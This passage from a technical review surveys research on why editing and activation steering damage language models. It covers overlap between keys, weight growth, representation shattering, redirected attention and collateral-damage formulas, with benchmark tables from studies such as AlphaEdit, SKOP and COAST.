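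Gu and colleagues provide a rough check on the rate of growth. They edited GPT-2 XL with ROME and added up the absolute changes to all the weights in the matrix. The total rose sevenfold, from about 9,100 after one edit to 63,200 after fifteen. If the edits were equal in size and changed the same weights, the total would rise roughly fourfold for independent edits and fifteenfold for edits that all pushed the same way. However, the total also rises faster when edits change different weights, so it cannot show how much the edits were aligned. It also measures changes to the weights, not the disturbance to any particular fact.

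The analysis in *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) assumes that the weight changes from any two edits never oppose each other. Under this assumption, the total change grows at least as fast as it would for unrelated edits, but not necessarily linearly.

Small random overlaps cannot easily explain the speed of the collapse either. According to the table, an unrelated fact would have received only a tenth of a full edit after 100 edits, by which point ROME had ruined Llama 2. PMET failed on Mistral even more abruptly, between the tenth and twentieth edits. Either some edits are far larger than others, or the pushes share a direction, or damage from earlier edits makes later edits more damaging. ROME's formula allows for this last possibility because it calculates each change from the current matrix. Once earlier edits have distorted a key's value, the next edit must correct the distortion as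 well as insert the new fact.

Overlap is therefore part of the explanation, because it follows from the algebra that an edit with p = 0 cannot affect another fact through the edited matrix. The effect also depends on the size of the edit, which is multiplied by p.

### Edited weights grow

Xu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression*, emphasise the size of the edits. In GPT-2 XL, the sum of the absolute values of the weights in the edited matrix rose by 317% over a series of edits with ROME and by 61% with MEMIT. Ordinary fine-tuning changed this sum by at most 0.27% in the layers they examined.

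A rise of 317% means that, by this measure, the accumulated edits were at least three times as large as the original matrix. Even a modest overlap with changes that large could outweigh the matrix's original contribution. The comparison with fine-tuning is less clear, because fine-tuning spreads its changes over many layers and the two methods did not have to store the same facts equally well.

Limiting how much each edit changes the weights helps preserve unrelated abilities. Gu and colleagues kept only the 40% of entries in each update that changed the weights most proportionally, and set the rest to zero. The model retained over 94% of its editing performance and did better on most unrelated tasks, although sentiment analysis remained a problem. Xu, Ma and colleagues restricted each edit to the most important dimensions of the new value and penalised large edits, which preserved more than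 70% of general abilities.

Weight growth and overlap are compatible explanations of the damage. Halving an update halves its effect on every other fact, whatever the overlaps are. Weight growth and overlap are also linked through C⁻¹. When the keys of many facts are similar, ROME has to build an edit from the small differences between them, which requires larger weights, as in the two-capitals example. Similar keys can therefore cause damage both by letting edits affect other facts and by making those edits larger.

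### Representation shattering

An edit may also distort the relationships a model has learned between its facts. Nishi and colleagues studied this by training a small two-layer transformer on an artificial world in which they knew every fact. The world contained 2,048 entities arranged in three separate rings, each in a random order. Each ring had eight relations, such as "two places clockwise", for a total of 24. The researchers turned random walks around the rings into training text and trained the model to predict the next item.

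Before editing, the model recalled 94% to 99% of the facts, depending on the ring. It could also infer facts that the training text never stated directly, such as the reverse of a known relation. When the researchers plotted the model's activations for the entities, the points formed rings in the same order as in the data.

They then used ROME to replace a correct fact with a false one. They measured an edit's distance as the number of places between the old answer and the new one. One ring contained the edited fact, another supplied facts that the editing method was supposed to protect, and the third played no part in the edit. The next table shows the average change in recall on the third ring, in percentage points. It also includes results for AlphaEdit, a later method described below.

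| Distance of the edit | ROME | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.8 | −0.9 |
| 2 | −67.0 | −47.5 |
| 3 | −76.1 | −59.6 |
| 4 | −77.9 | −66.1 |

Inserting a single false fact could destroy most of the model's knowledge about an unrelated ring. Even when ROME edits corrected a mistake, they lowered recall by about 22 points on all three rings.

The rings in the activations broke up as accuracy fell. Nishi and colleagues call this representation shattering, and they measured it as the relative change in the distances between all pairs of entities. Across corrective edits, this measure accounted for about 90% of the variation in accuracy.

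The correlation is weaker evidence of a cause than it seems, because the model computes its answers from these activations, and anything that ruins the answers is likely to distort the activations too. The experiments with distance are more persuasive because the researchers controlled how far the edit had to move an entity. But a more distant answer probably also requires a larger change in value, which in Hu and colleagues' formula does more harm to every overlapping fact. Shattering may just be the form interference takes in a model whose facts form a regular pattern.

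The artificial model also had only 24 dimensions in its residual stream for 2,048 entities. This makes the minimum typical overlap about 0.2, compared with 0.016 in the earlier example of a million features in 4,096 dimensions. This greater overlap could explain why one edit did so much damage in the artificial model, while Llama 2 withstood 20 ROME edits.

Nishi and colleagues found a similar but much weaker effect in language models than in the artificial world. In Llama 3 8B, the activations for the months of the year also form a ring. They used MEMIT to insert 36 false statements about which month comes eight, nine or ten months after another. As the inserted answers went from one month off to three, the ring became more distorted and accuracy on a corrected version of MMLU gradually fell. In GPT-2 XL, editing the model to place a city in the country furthest away in its activations caused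 about 15% more distortion on average than placing it in the nearest one.

### AlphaEdit as a remedy and a test

If edits do harm by overlapping with the keys of other facts, preventing the overlap should prevent the harm. AlphaEdit, which Fang and colleagues published in 2025, tries to do this. It collects the keys of knowledge to preserve in a matrix K₀ and finds the directions that none of them use, known as the null space. A projection P then removes everything else from the update, so that PK₀ = 0 and

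(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

In theory, the model retrieves exactly the same values for the preserved facts after any number of edits of any size. The method also includes a term that penalises interference with facts from earlier edits.

The guarantee requires unused directions, and these may not exist. Liu and colleagues note that the preserved keys typically span the whole space, so any nonzero update changes the output for at least one of them. AlphaEdit treats directions that the keys use very little as unused, so each edit slightly disturbs the preserved facts. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) notes that the projection is also approximate because researchers estimate it from a limited sample of keys.

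Liu and colleagues measured this leakage in Llama 3 8B over 2,000 edits. Contrary to the theory, it grew throughout and often exceeded MEMIT's. Their own method, BetaEdit, restores a penalty for disturbing old facts and periodically recalculates the projection to cover earlier edits too. They report that it still works after 10,000 edits, when most existing methods have failed.

*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) reproduced the original paper's main scores after 2,000 edits, then continued to 10,000. One score covers the edited facts. The other covers neighbouring facts, which involve the same relation but closely related subjects, and which should not change.

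| Model | Facts tested | Before | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | edited | 7.8% | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | neighbouring | 89.5% | 69.0% | 49.5% | 52.9% |
| GPT-J | edited | 15.7% | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% |
| GPT-J | neighbouring | 83.4% | 75.7% | 51.4% | 62.2% |

Llama 3's score on neighbouring facts had already fallen by about 20 points after 2,000 edits with AlphaEdit, even though almost all the edits had succeeded. Suresh and Hariharan found little change on general benchmarks up to about 3,000 edits. Llama 3's MMLU score, on a scale from 0 to 1, then fell from around 0.6 to nearly 0.1 by 10,000 edits.

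The results at 5,000 edits call for caution. The score for edited facts measures how often the new answer is more probable than the old one, so a model that guesses would get about 50%. All four models that Suresh and Hariharan tested were within two points of that level. GPT-J then recovered almost completely, which is hard to explain if the edits had destroyed its knowledge. They say the recovery could be an artefact of the evaluation. They also found that edited models often wrote incoherent text, and could not tell whether AlphaEdit or a fault in its published code was responsible.

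AlphaEdit also failed to insert most new facts in Gemma 2 2B. Suresh and Hariharan attribute this to a step in Gemma that rescales the output of each feed-forward layer, so that a change to the weights no longer adds a predictable amount to the residual stream. AlphaEdit failed in Phi-3 as well, but that model barely distinguished true answers from false ones in their test even before editing.

AlphaEdit's partial success supports the view that overlap between keys matters. Llama 3 kept most of its general abilities through 3,000 AlphaEdit edits, whereas Llama 2's fell to zero within 100 edits with ROME and 500 with MEMIT. The models and batch sizes differed, so this comparison is only suggestive. Nishi and colleagues made a fairer comparison by testing AlphaEdit and another method on the same model. Correcting a mistake lowered the score on the uninvolved ring by about 22 points with the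 other method and 4 with AlphaEdit. But AlphaEdit still lost 48 to 66 points when the false answer was two or more places away from the correct one.

Liu and colleagues found that taking account of earlier edits greatly improved MMLU scores. Their analysis shows that this reduces both the interference between edits and the total growth of the weights, so the improvement can't be attributed to reduced overlap alone. They also tried shrinking MEMIT's updates without regard to which facts the earlier edits had changed, which limited the growth somewhat but made the edits less successful. An experiment to isolate the effect of overlap would hold the size of the weight change fixed and vary only its overlap with other keys.

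### What carries over to steering

At the layer where it acts, an edit works like a steering vector applied only to matching inputs. The edit adds p(k_e, k_j)·δ to a token with the key k_j, where δ is the change the edit makes to its own fact. Steering adds αv to every token it targets. In both cases, the damage depends on overlap and the size of the added vector. A later section describes a framework that treats editing and steering as one kind of change.

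A single edit has little effect on unrelated questions because its push depends on the key. With an overlap of 0.01, an unrelated question receives 1% of the push. If an engineer instead added the same δ as a steering vector at full strength, every question would receive all of it. By this estimate, one steering vector can disturb an unrelated question as much as 100 edits that all push the same way, or 10,000 edits with independent signs. So steering can immediately cause broad damage that editing usually causes only after many edits.

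Edits also persist until someone restores the old weights, and each new edit modifies a matrix that earlier edits have already changed. Steering does not accumulate in the weights, so the number of edits a model can undergo before it fails does not imply a limit on steering.

The overlap that Hu and colleagues measured does not carry over to steering. Their formula includes whitening because ROME uses C⁻¹ to choose its update, and their keys describe which inputs will trigger an edit. The effect of steering depends on the vector's overlap with the directions that later layers read, which none of the editing experiments measured. AlphaEdit's remedy would need the same adjustment. To protect other facts from steering, an engineer would have to keep the vector out of the directions that later layers use to answer questions, rather than the directions of those facts' keys.

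## How later layers fail when an activation is pushed

When an engineer steers a model at an intermediate layer, the later layers receive an activation that the earlier layers did not compute. A small push can change the answer more than a larger one if the later layers react strongly to the small push and cancel most of the larger one.

### Activations unlike those in training

Xu and colleagues describe steering and weight changes as one kind of operation. A linear layer with weights W and constant b turns an activation h into

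h_next = (W + m₁ΔW)h + (b + m₂Δb)

Steering changes only b, so every input receives the same push, m₂Δb. Fine-tuning and LoRA, which trains a small matrix to add to the original weights, both change W. Their push, m₁ΔWh, depends on the input, as does the push from a ROME edit. The multipliers m₁ and m₂ scale a finished change up or down, so the researchers could draw the same kind of strength curve for steering, fine-tuning and LoRA.

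They measured two effects. Each test question came with a pair of answers, one that showed the target concept and one that showed its opposite, such as a glowing and a damning restaurant review. If the model gives these answers the probabilities P₊ and P₋, then

preference = log(P₊ / P₋)

utility = log((P₊ + P₋) / (1 − P₊ − P₋))

Suppose the model gives the glowing review a probability of 3% and the damning one 1%. Preference is then 1.1 and utility is −3.2. If steering changes the probabilities to 0.9% and 0.1%, preference rises to 2.2 but utility falls to −4.6.

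The researchers interpret utility as the ability to write a valid answer, whichever opinion it expresses. But the formula counts every text other than those two reviews as a failure. If steering makes the model write a third review that is just as good, utility still falls, so a drop in utility can reflect a harmless change of wording as well as damage.

Xu and colleagues tested Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B on psychopathy, power-seeking and ten concepts from AxBench. Steering vectors, LoRA and direct weight changes gave very similar curves for preference and utility. As strength increased, preference rose roughly in a straight line at first, then levelled off. Utility peaked near zero strength, fell in both directions from there, and also levelled off.

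To explain the fall, they assume that ordinary text produces activations in or near a limited region, which they call the activation manifold, and that later layers decode an activation less reliably the further it lies from this region. They describe the reliability, or validity, at strength m as

D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)²/L)^(−p)

Here m₀ is the strength at which the steered activation meets the manifold, L is larger the more slowly it leaves, and p controls how steeply validity falls. With m₀ = 0, L = 4 and p = 1, validity is 0.8 at a strength of 1, 0.5 at 2 and 0.2 at 4. Utility is a constant plus a multiple of D(m). Preference is a constant plus D(m) times a linear function of m, so it can rise at first and then flatten.

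The curves accounted for 96% to 99% of the variation in utility in every condition, and for more than 95% of the variation in preference in most conditions. The fit was usually as good on held-out questions, although one curve for preference accounted for only 70% of the variation. However, the researchers fitted new curves to the held-out questions instead of testing whether the original curves could predict those results.

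They assumed, without measuring it, that the distance from normal activations grows with steering strength. They did not specify the manifold's shape, and they estimated m₀, L and p from the same scores that the distance was supposed to explain. Utility sometimes rose slightly under a weak push, and they suggest that in those cases the unsteered activation may not lie exactly on the manifold. That is possible, but the explanation is hard to refute if it allows normal activations to lie off the manifold of normal activations.

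Their improved training method, SPLIT, rewards the model for giving both answers a high probability and for keeping a gap between them. Its objective contains no term for distance, so it does not test the assumption either.

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that adding a random steering vector almost surely produces activations that no prompt could produce. Prompts are made of discrete tokens, so the activations they produce are separate points in a continuous space, and even a random push a billionth of the activation's length would almost surely miss them all. The theorem therefore doesn't show that steered activations are far from those that prompts can produce, or that later layers handle them badly.

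*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) comes closer to a direct test. It compares ordinary steering, which moves activations in a straight line, with steering that follows the curved surface on which they lie. Steering along the surface kept outputs close to those the model produces without intervention, while steering in a straight line moved them far away. When the researchers searched for activations that would produce a natural sequence of outputs, they found nearly the same curved path. Leaving the surface therefore seems to make outputs less natural. However, an unnatural output can still be factually correct, and the comparison did not involve exam questions.

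### Redirected attention

A steered activation can also make the model read from the wrong tokens. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, studied this in a form of steering where the effect on attention is easy to calculate. An attention head computes a query q for the current token and a key kⱼ for each token it can read from. The score of token j is

sⱼ = q·kⱼ / √d

where d is the number of entries in a key. If an engineer adds a steering vector r to the query with strength λ, the score becomes

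(q + λr)·kⱼ / √d = sⱼ + λ(r·kⱼ) / √d

The extra term depends on how well the token's key matches the steering vector. The head converts its scores into weights that add up to 1, and adding the same number to every score would leave those weights unchanged. The weights depend only on the differences between scores, and steering shifts the difference between tokens j and i by λr·(kⱼ − kᵢ)/√d.

Small shifts in attention scores can greatly change the attention weights. If one token scores 6 points higher than each of 100 others, it receives 80% of the head's attention. If steering cuts that lead to 4 points, its share falls to 35%.

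Luo and colleagues found that in prompts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens typically received 80% of a head's attention. Steering often shifted attention from these tokens to the rest, and stronger steering shifted more of it.

The first attempted fix was to prevent any redirection of attention by removing from the steering vector the directions along which keys vary most. This protected performance on unrelated tasks, but removing directions that held as little as 20% of the variance in the keys also largely eliminated the steering effect. Query steering works by changing what the model attends to, so blocking every change in attention also blocks the intended effect.

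Their method, SKOP, removes only the parts of the vector that shift attention from focus tokens to other tokens, and only in the 20% of heads most prone to such shifts. The next table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B. The first column shows results for one of the four behaviours they steered towards, and the other columns show accuracy on unrelated tasks, averaged over all four behaviours. The last row shows results for the usual method of adding a vector to the residual stream.

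| Method | Truthfulness (target) | Science | Common sense | Mathematics | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 46.1 | 66.3% | 70.5% | 75.2% | 26.2% |
| Query steering | 66.1 | 34.2% | 38.3% | 22.5% | 11.5% |
| Query steering with SKOP | 65.9 | 65.0% | 65.2% | 66.6% | 25.0% |
| Residual-stream steering | 76.8 | 25.0% | 27.5% | 14.0% | 14.5% |

Luo and colleagues report that SKOP makes the loss on unrelated tasks 5 to 7 times smaller. The reduction in this table is slightly larger, from an average of 33 points to 4. They chose the strength that steered each behaviour best, without regard to the other tasks, so a more cautious choice would probably have caused smaller losses even without SKOP.

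This is stronger evidence of a cause than a correlation between attention and accuracy would be. When the researchers split the steering vectors in the most affected heads, the part that SKOP removes caused most of the damage and the part it keeps produced most of the steering. SKOP also preserved most of the vectors' length, so it did not work simply by weakening the push. SKOP needs sample questions to identify the focus tokens, so it could have been tuned to the tests, but this is less likely because samples from a single subject area worked about as well as a mixture.

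In one example, a model steered towards power-seeking wrote that a mathematics problem did not give the cost of a pizza, although the prompt stated it. With SKOP, the model solved the problem and its output still expressed a desire for power. The damage grew with the length of the text. The researchers hid a piece of information in a document and steered the model to put its answers in quotation marks. With query steering, retrieval was 99.5% in documents of 1,000 tokens but fell to 72.6% at 16,000 tokens. At the longer length, it was 97.8% without steering and 88.2% with SKOP.

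These are failures to read information in the prompt. Exam questions often require a fact stored in the weights, but recalling such a fact also depends on attention. Geva and colleagues found that blocking attention to the subject of a question could cut the probability of the right answer by more than half. Redirecting attention away from the subject should have a similar but weaker effect.

SKOP's results apply only to query steering. A vector added to the residual stream changes keys, values and the input to the feed-forward layers as well as queries. In a simplified case, suppose the vector changes every query by λa and every key by λb. Leaving out the factor 1/√d, the score becomes

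(q + λa)·(kⱼ + λb) = q·kⱼ + λa·kⱼ + λq·b + λ²a·b

The last two terms are the same for every token j and cancel, leaving the same kind of term as in query steering. In a real model they don't cancel exactly, because the model rescales activations and mixes each token's position into its queries and keys. They also don't cancel if the engineer steers only the tokens after the prompt, because the prompt keys then lack the change b. Residual-stream steering therefore probably redirects attention too, but Luo and colleagues did not measure how much of its damage comes from this.

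### How much disturbance later layers absorb

Models tolerate some disturbance to their activations. Jing, Wu and colleagues measured this in Llama 2 7B in *Beyond Layer Importance in Layer-wise Sparsity* (2026), a study of pruning, which shrinks a model by deleting weights. They added random noise at one layer and tracked the resulting difference in later layers as a fraction of the activation's length. Noise equal to 1% of that length grew when added in an early layer but shrank steadily in most middle and late layers, where the activation also turned back towards its original direction. Layers a few places apart could differ considerably.

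Noise a hundred times smaller, at 0.01%, grew from every layer Jing and colleagues reported. They suggest that tiny disturbances pass through the network almost linearly and accumulate, while larger ones engage its nonlinear parts, which pull the activation back. Rounding errors could also explain some of the growth. *Chaos in reason* (2026), which tracked small disturbances in a similar way, found that 16-bit arithmetic kept them from falling below about 0.05% of the largest typical activation values, which is above the 0.01% noise level. Jing and colleagues argue that the smooth transition between the two patterns rules out a numerical artefact. But if they used 16-bit arithmetic, a shrinking disturbance plus a constant rounding error would also produce a smooth transition.

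Measuring the difference relative to the activation's length is also misleading, because activations tend to grow from layer to layer, so a difference of constant size would appear to shrink. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) instead injects a steering vector and measures how much of the push remains along its original direction, without dividing by the activation's length. That amount decayed exponentially over the later layers. Since the residual stream carries the injected vector forward unchanged, the later layers must have added something in the opposite direction.

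There is a limit to how much they can cancel. Taimeskhanov and colleagues write the steered activation at the top of the network as

h + αv + R(α)

where h is the original activation, αv is the push, and R(α) covers every change in what the later layers add. Each layer rescales its input before using it, so R(α) stays bounded however large α becomes. Suppose the later layers can cancel at most 10 units of push. They might remove a push of 8 completely, but a push of 20 would leave at least 10. A limit of this kind could explain why accuracy stays flat under weak steering and then falls. This is an inference from the formula, and none of these studies measured the limit or compared it with the strength at which exam scores drop.

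In *Chaos in reason*, the total difference between disturbed and undisturbed activations grew rapidly in the first few layers, levelled off in the middle and shrank near the end. Its size in the middle layers was almost exactly proportional to the initial disturbance. The total difference can grow even as the push itself fades, because the difference can shrink along the original direction while growing along others.

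The effect of pushing an activation depends on the direction of the push as well as its size. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated activations at an early layer and measured the resulting change just before the final layer. Small rotations had little effect, a pattern called an activation plateau. They defined the plateau's edge as the smallest angle at which the change exceeded a threshold. This threshold was usually half the largest change that the less responsive of two directions could produce.

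In six models, directions for recognisable concepts, such as wealth or gender, needed a smaller push to reach the edge than mixtures of two such directions. The researchers summarise this with an exponent that equals 2 if the model treats a mixture like its components and exceeds 2 if it is more sensitive to the individual concepts. The exponent was about 2.3 for concept directions and about 2 for random ones. For two equally sensitive concepts, an exponent of 2.3 means that an even mixture needs a push only about 5% larger to reach the edge, which is a small but measurable difference. Sensitivity varied far more across directions in general, by a factor of up to about 70 on one measure of the change in output.

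Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim interpret the plateau as error correction. When a model stores features in overlapping directions, the features slightly disturb one another, and the model has to remove these disturbances without removing the features. This fits the earlier idea that thresholds stop small shifts in inactive features from having an effect. It also suggests that later layers would correct a push along a genuine feature less than most other pushes, because such a push resembles information they are supposed to use.

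These results don't establish a safe steering strength. Random noise of 1% is much smaller than a push half as long as the activation, and it spreads over thousands of dimensions, while steering pushes along only one. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used five-token texts and did not ask the models any questions, so the edge of their plateau may not be where answers start to go wrong.

### Size and sensitive directions

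Rescaling shrinks everything an activation originally contained. The reduction is about 11% when the push is half as long as the activation, as in the earlier example. It rises to 29% when the push is as long as the activation, 55% when it is twice as long, and 90% when it is ten times as long, which leaves later layers with little information about the question.

In Taimeskhanov and colleagues' theory, the probability of most words rises to a peak and then falls as steering gets stronger. Words unrelated to the target concept peak earlier than related ones, so there can be a range of strengths in which the target words are still becoming more likely and the model has not yet collapsed onto a few of them. The peaks depend on the prompt, so a strength that suits one question may be too high for another.

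Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, looked for directions in which even a small push has a large effect. They defined a loss that is low when the model is likely to begin its answer with a word typical of the target behaviour, such as "Great" for positive sentiment. They then calculated how sharply this loss curves as the steering vector changes. A small change u to the vector contributes

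½ uᵀHu

to the loss, in addition to any steady slope. The matrix H, which they call the steering Hessian, holds the curvature in every direction. They called the 15 directions with the greatest curvature sharp.

Only 1% to 5% of a typical steering vector's squared length lay along the sharp directions, but that small share can still cause most of the increase in loss. If the loss curves 100 times as strongly along those directions as along the others, a 3% share raises the loss about three times as much as the remaining 97%.

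Azizi and colleagues removed the sharp part from ordinary steering vectors, which changed each vector's length by less than 3%. In Llama 3.1 8B, this removal made the steered model's next-word probabilities three to four times closer to the unsteered model's. The removal also improved the intended behaviour in all 25 conditions they tested with longer answers. An ordinary vector meant to strengthen refusal instead lowered Qwen's refusal rate from 78% to 36–44%, depending on the layer. Without its sharp part, the vector raised the rate to 88–98%.

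SKOP also prevented much of the damage by removing a small part of a vector. But Azizi and colleagues studied sentiment, sycophancy, toxicity and refusal, and did not test unrelated knowledge. A smaller change in next-word probabilities suggests that the model would retain facts better too, though some of the change is the intended effect of steering. Azizi and colleagues also estimated the sharp directions from 12 prompts at a low strength, then used stronger steering for longer answers, where the curvature may be different.

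One of their control experiments, which bears on the off-distribution explanation, compared the sharp directions with those along which normal activations vary most. The two sets overlapped no more than random sets of directions do. How far activations normally vary along a direction is therefore separate from how strongly the output reacts to changes along it. A short push in a sensitive direction could do more harm than a long push in a less sensitive one, and a single distance from the manifold would not capture this.

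### When the text collapses but exam scores hold

Steering can make a model's longer answers much worse while barely changing its accuracy on exams. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B towards and away from six traits, including evil, humour and hallucination. As steering grew stronger, the models' writing became incoherent, but even then MMLU scores fell by no more than 0.5% for every trait except hallucination. The exception is consistent with the MMLU loss that the Anthropic Fellows researchers saw when they steered the same Qwen model against hallucination.

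Taimeskhanov and colleagues found the opposite for evil, with MMLU accuracy falling as steering grew stronger. The difference may come from where the two groups applied the vector. Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered every token of the prompt, which affected how the model processed the exam question. Izawa and colleagues steered only the response, so the model processed the question without steering. If it then had to give only a letter, steering had little opportunity to interfere. The two groups also used mostly different models and vectors of different lengths, so this explanation needs a direct test.

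Errors can also build up in a long answer. If steering gives each token a 1% chance of derailing the text, a 200-token answer stays on track only 13% of the time. In Mistral 7B, Azizi and colleagues found that the gap between the steered and unsteered models' next-word probabilities grew almost fourfold over 100 tokens.

The collapse depends on the direction of the push as well as its size. Izawa and colleagues found that coherence broke down at lower strengths when they amplified a trait than when they reversed the same vector to suppress it. This may be because amplification takes activations further from those in training, since a helpful assistant rarely produces extreme versions of these traits. However, the judge's coherence score also penalized hallucinations, so some of the fall may reflect false statements in otherwise readable text.

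The researchers attribute the damage to noise in the residual stream, which carries information about many things besides the target trait. This explanation is closer to the problem of mixed steering vectors than to a failure in later layers. To avoid the noise, they steered only the three attention heads in each model that contributed most to all six traits. For humour in Qwen, the highest average trait score they could reach with coherence above 80 out of 100 rose from 17.8 to 60.7. Steering the heads gave the best result in 20 of 24 comparisons across the two models.

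When the researchers amplified harmful traits, steering the heads sometimes lowered accuracy on the MMLU exam more than steering the residual stream did. A method that keeps the text readable can therefore still do more damage to exam scores, so engineers need to check both.

### What a good fit leaves open

Measurements inside the model can distinguish failures that produce the same benchmark result. In the pizza problem, a benchmark records only that the answer was wrong. Attention weights can show whether the model stopped attending to the price, and restoring that attention shows whether the change contributed to the error. Attention weights alone can't rule out that the change was a symptom of some other failure.

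Xu and colleagues' curves lack an equivalent step. Near zero, with m₀ = 0, their validity formula reduces to

D(m) ≈ 1 − (p/L)m²

Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived the same quadratic start without reference to later layers or a manifold, and their result for very strong steering gives the same flat end. A close fit therefore doesn't show which of the two explanations is right. The validity formula is also flexible, with up to eight adjustable numbers for each utility curve.

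The similar curves for LoRA, weight changes and steering are also inconclusive. All three methods change next-word probabilities, so they could produce similar curves even if each disrupted a different part of the model.

A better test would measure distance from normal activations without using the utility scores, then use that distance to predict the damage from new steering vectors. Researchers could compare two pushes of equal length and equal sensitivity, as Azizi and colleagues define it, with one push along the surface where normal activations lie and the other away from it. If the push away from the surface caused many more wrong answers, distance would explain damage that length and sensitivity do not. Recording attention at the same time would show whether the model attended to the wrong tokens or later layers mishandled the right ones.

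## Does overlap between directions predict the damage?

If overlap between directions causes the side effects of steering, then a measure of overlap should predict which steering vectors will do the most harm. Results from several 2026 studies are mixed. Overlap helps to predict side effects, but the obvious measure, which compares one steering vector with another, explains less than a quarter of the variation in them.

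### A formula for collateral damage

In *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, Nguyen and colleagues turn overlap into a single number. Let h be the original activation, x the steered one and f the direction of an unrelated feature. Steering shifts that feature's readout by f·(x − h). Squaring the shift, so that rises and falls both count, and averaging over all unrelated features gives the collateral damage:

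(x − h)ᵀΣ(x − h)

The matrix Σ is the average of ffᵀ over those features, and it describes how crowded each direction is. Suppose activations have two dimensions and Σ is diagonal with entries 0.9 and 0.1. A push of length 1 then causes damage of 0.9 along the horizontal axis and 0.1 along the vertical axis.

Nobody has a complete list of a model's features, so the researchers estimated Σ from ordinary activations. They ran web text through the model, collected 100,000 activations at each place where they steered, rescaled each to length one, and averaged hhᵀ. ROME's matrix C has much the same form. This estimate of Σ measures how heavily ordinary text uses a direction, so common features count for more than rare ones.

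The researchers steered Qwen2.5 14B and compared collateral damage with accuracy on six short benchmarks, including versions of MMLU and school mathematics. The correlation was below −0.9 on every benchmark, so they concluded that the formula reliably predicts lost accuracy.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the points on each graph come from two steering methods at many different strengths. Stronger steering raises the formula's value and also lowers accuracy, so the two would move together whatever caused the errors. For plain addition, x − h is simply αd, where d is the steering vector, and the formula becomes

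α²(dᵀΣd)

The part in brackets is constant for any given vector. A different Σ would change that constant but not the correlation, so the results for plain addition can't show that Σ describes the features correctly. A proper test would vary the push's direction while keeping its length fixed, and check whether the formula still predicted accuracy.

### Steering around crowded directions

Nguyen and colleagues' own steering method, COAST, provides a better test of whether Σ captures what makes steering harmful. COAST rotates the activation until it has the required alignment with the steering vector, then adjusts the activation to reduce collateral damage without changing its alignment or length. If Σ does capture the harm, COAST should preserve more accuracy than rotation alone.

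The table shows averages over the full range of steering strengths. Steering success is the percentage of test prompts on which steering had its intended effect.

| Model | Accuracy, rotation | Accuracy, COAST | Steering success, rotation | Steering success, COAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.95% | 65.70% | 51.67% | 52.13% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.10% | 60.43% | 52.68% | 54.76% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 71.41% | 71.39% | 7.64% | 6.93% |
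| Gemma 2 9B | 71.88% | 72.17% | 19.28% | 19.48% |

Avoiding crowded directions made almost no difference to accuracy, which changed by at most 0.33 percentage points. That is about two of the 600 questions across six benchmarks of 100 questions each.

However, COAST took only one step away from the rotated activation, so the two methods produced similar activations by design. Nguyen and colleagues prove that their procedure reaches the least damaging activation in the limit of many tiny steps, so taking more and smaller steps might have preserved more accuracy.

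Σ may also be the wrong weighting. If damage comes from leaving the region of normal activations, a push along a heavily used direction should be relatively safe, because activations usually vary more there. The vertical push in the two-dimensional example would then be the more dangerous one, but the collateral-damage formula ranks it as the safer one. Both rankings may be unreliable, because the sharp directions that Azizi and colleagues identified overlapped with the directions of greatest variation only about as much as chance would predict.

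### How much does constant length explain?

COAST had up to 20 points higher accuracy than plain addition at the same steering success. Rotation alone performed almost as well, so Σ cannot explain most of this gain. Both methods keep the activation's length constant, which is an obvious candidate explanation.

But both methods also push unrelated tokens less than plain addition, which gives every token the same push. They limit a token's new alignment with the steering vector to the size of its existing alignment. If a token in a chemistry question starts with an alignment of 0.05, they can only move it to between 0.05 and −0.05, a push of at most 10% of the activation's length. This difference alone could protect accuracy on exam questions.

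Nguyen and colleagues also steered just after the model had rescaled its activations, so any change in their length carried through fully to the next computation. Most engineers add vectors to the residual stream before rescaling, where extra length has less effect. Plain addition may therefore have done worse in this comparison than it usually would.

Aparin and Gaintseva isolated the effect of length more directly. One of their methods adds just enough of the steering vector to each token's activation to reach a chosen alignment. Rotating the activation to the same alignment gives the same direction, so the two results differ only in length. For example, an activation that starts at right angles to the steering vector reaches an alignment of 0.7 when the added vector is 0.98 times its length, and it ends up 1.4 times as long.

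Under strong steering, rotation often did more damage than addition at the same alignment. It should have done less if keeping the activation's length constant protected the model. The partial repair described earlier, lengthening the rotated activation by up to 20%, reduced perplexity by a factor of up to 1.8. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. At an alignment of 0.7, the model predicted text best with the longest activations in every split of the data.

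It is unclear why extra length helps. Crowding at a fixed length, which Aparin and Gaintseva suspect, does not fully explain it, because multiplying an activation by 1.2 does not change any feature's share of it. The next layer rescales its input, so the extra length should make almost no difference there. Extra length may help because it makes the later layers' additions smaller relative to the activation, which would be useful if those layers were responding badly to the steered activation.

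### Side effects among 67 behaviours

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues tested whether similar steering vectors have similar effects. They steered two Gemma 3 models and Qwen2.5 7B towards and away from about 50 behaviours, including empathy, concise answers and asking clarifying questions. A separate model scored each reply for 67 behaviours, mostly from 1 to 4. They defined the side effect of behaviour A on behaviour B as the change in B's score as they steered A more strongly.

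Depending on the model, 33% to 50% of the pairs had a significant side effect, with a median size of 0.20 to 0.25 points. In all three models, one pattern explained about 64% of the variation. Steering tended to make replies either more elaborate, with more examples and suggestions, or terser. In unsteered replies, the strongest pattern among the same scores explained at most 10% of the variation, so the scoring method alone did not create the pattern seen under steering.

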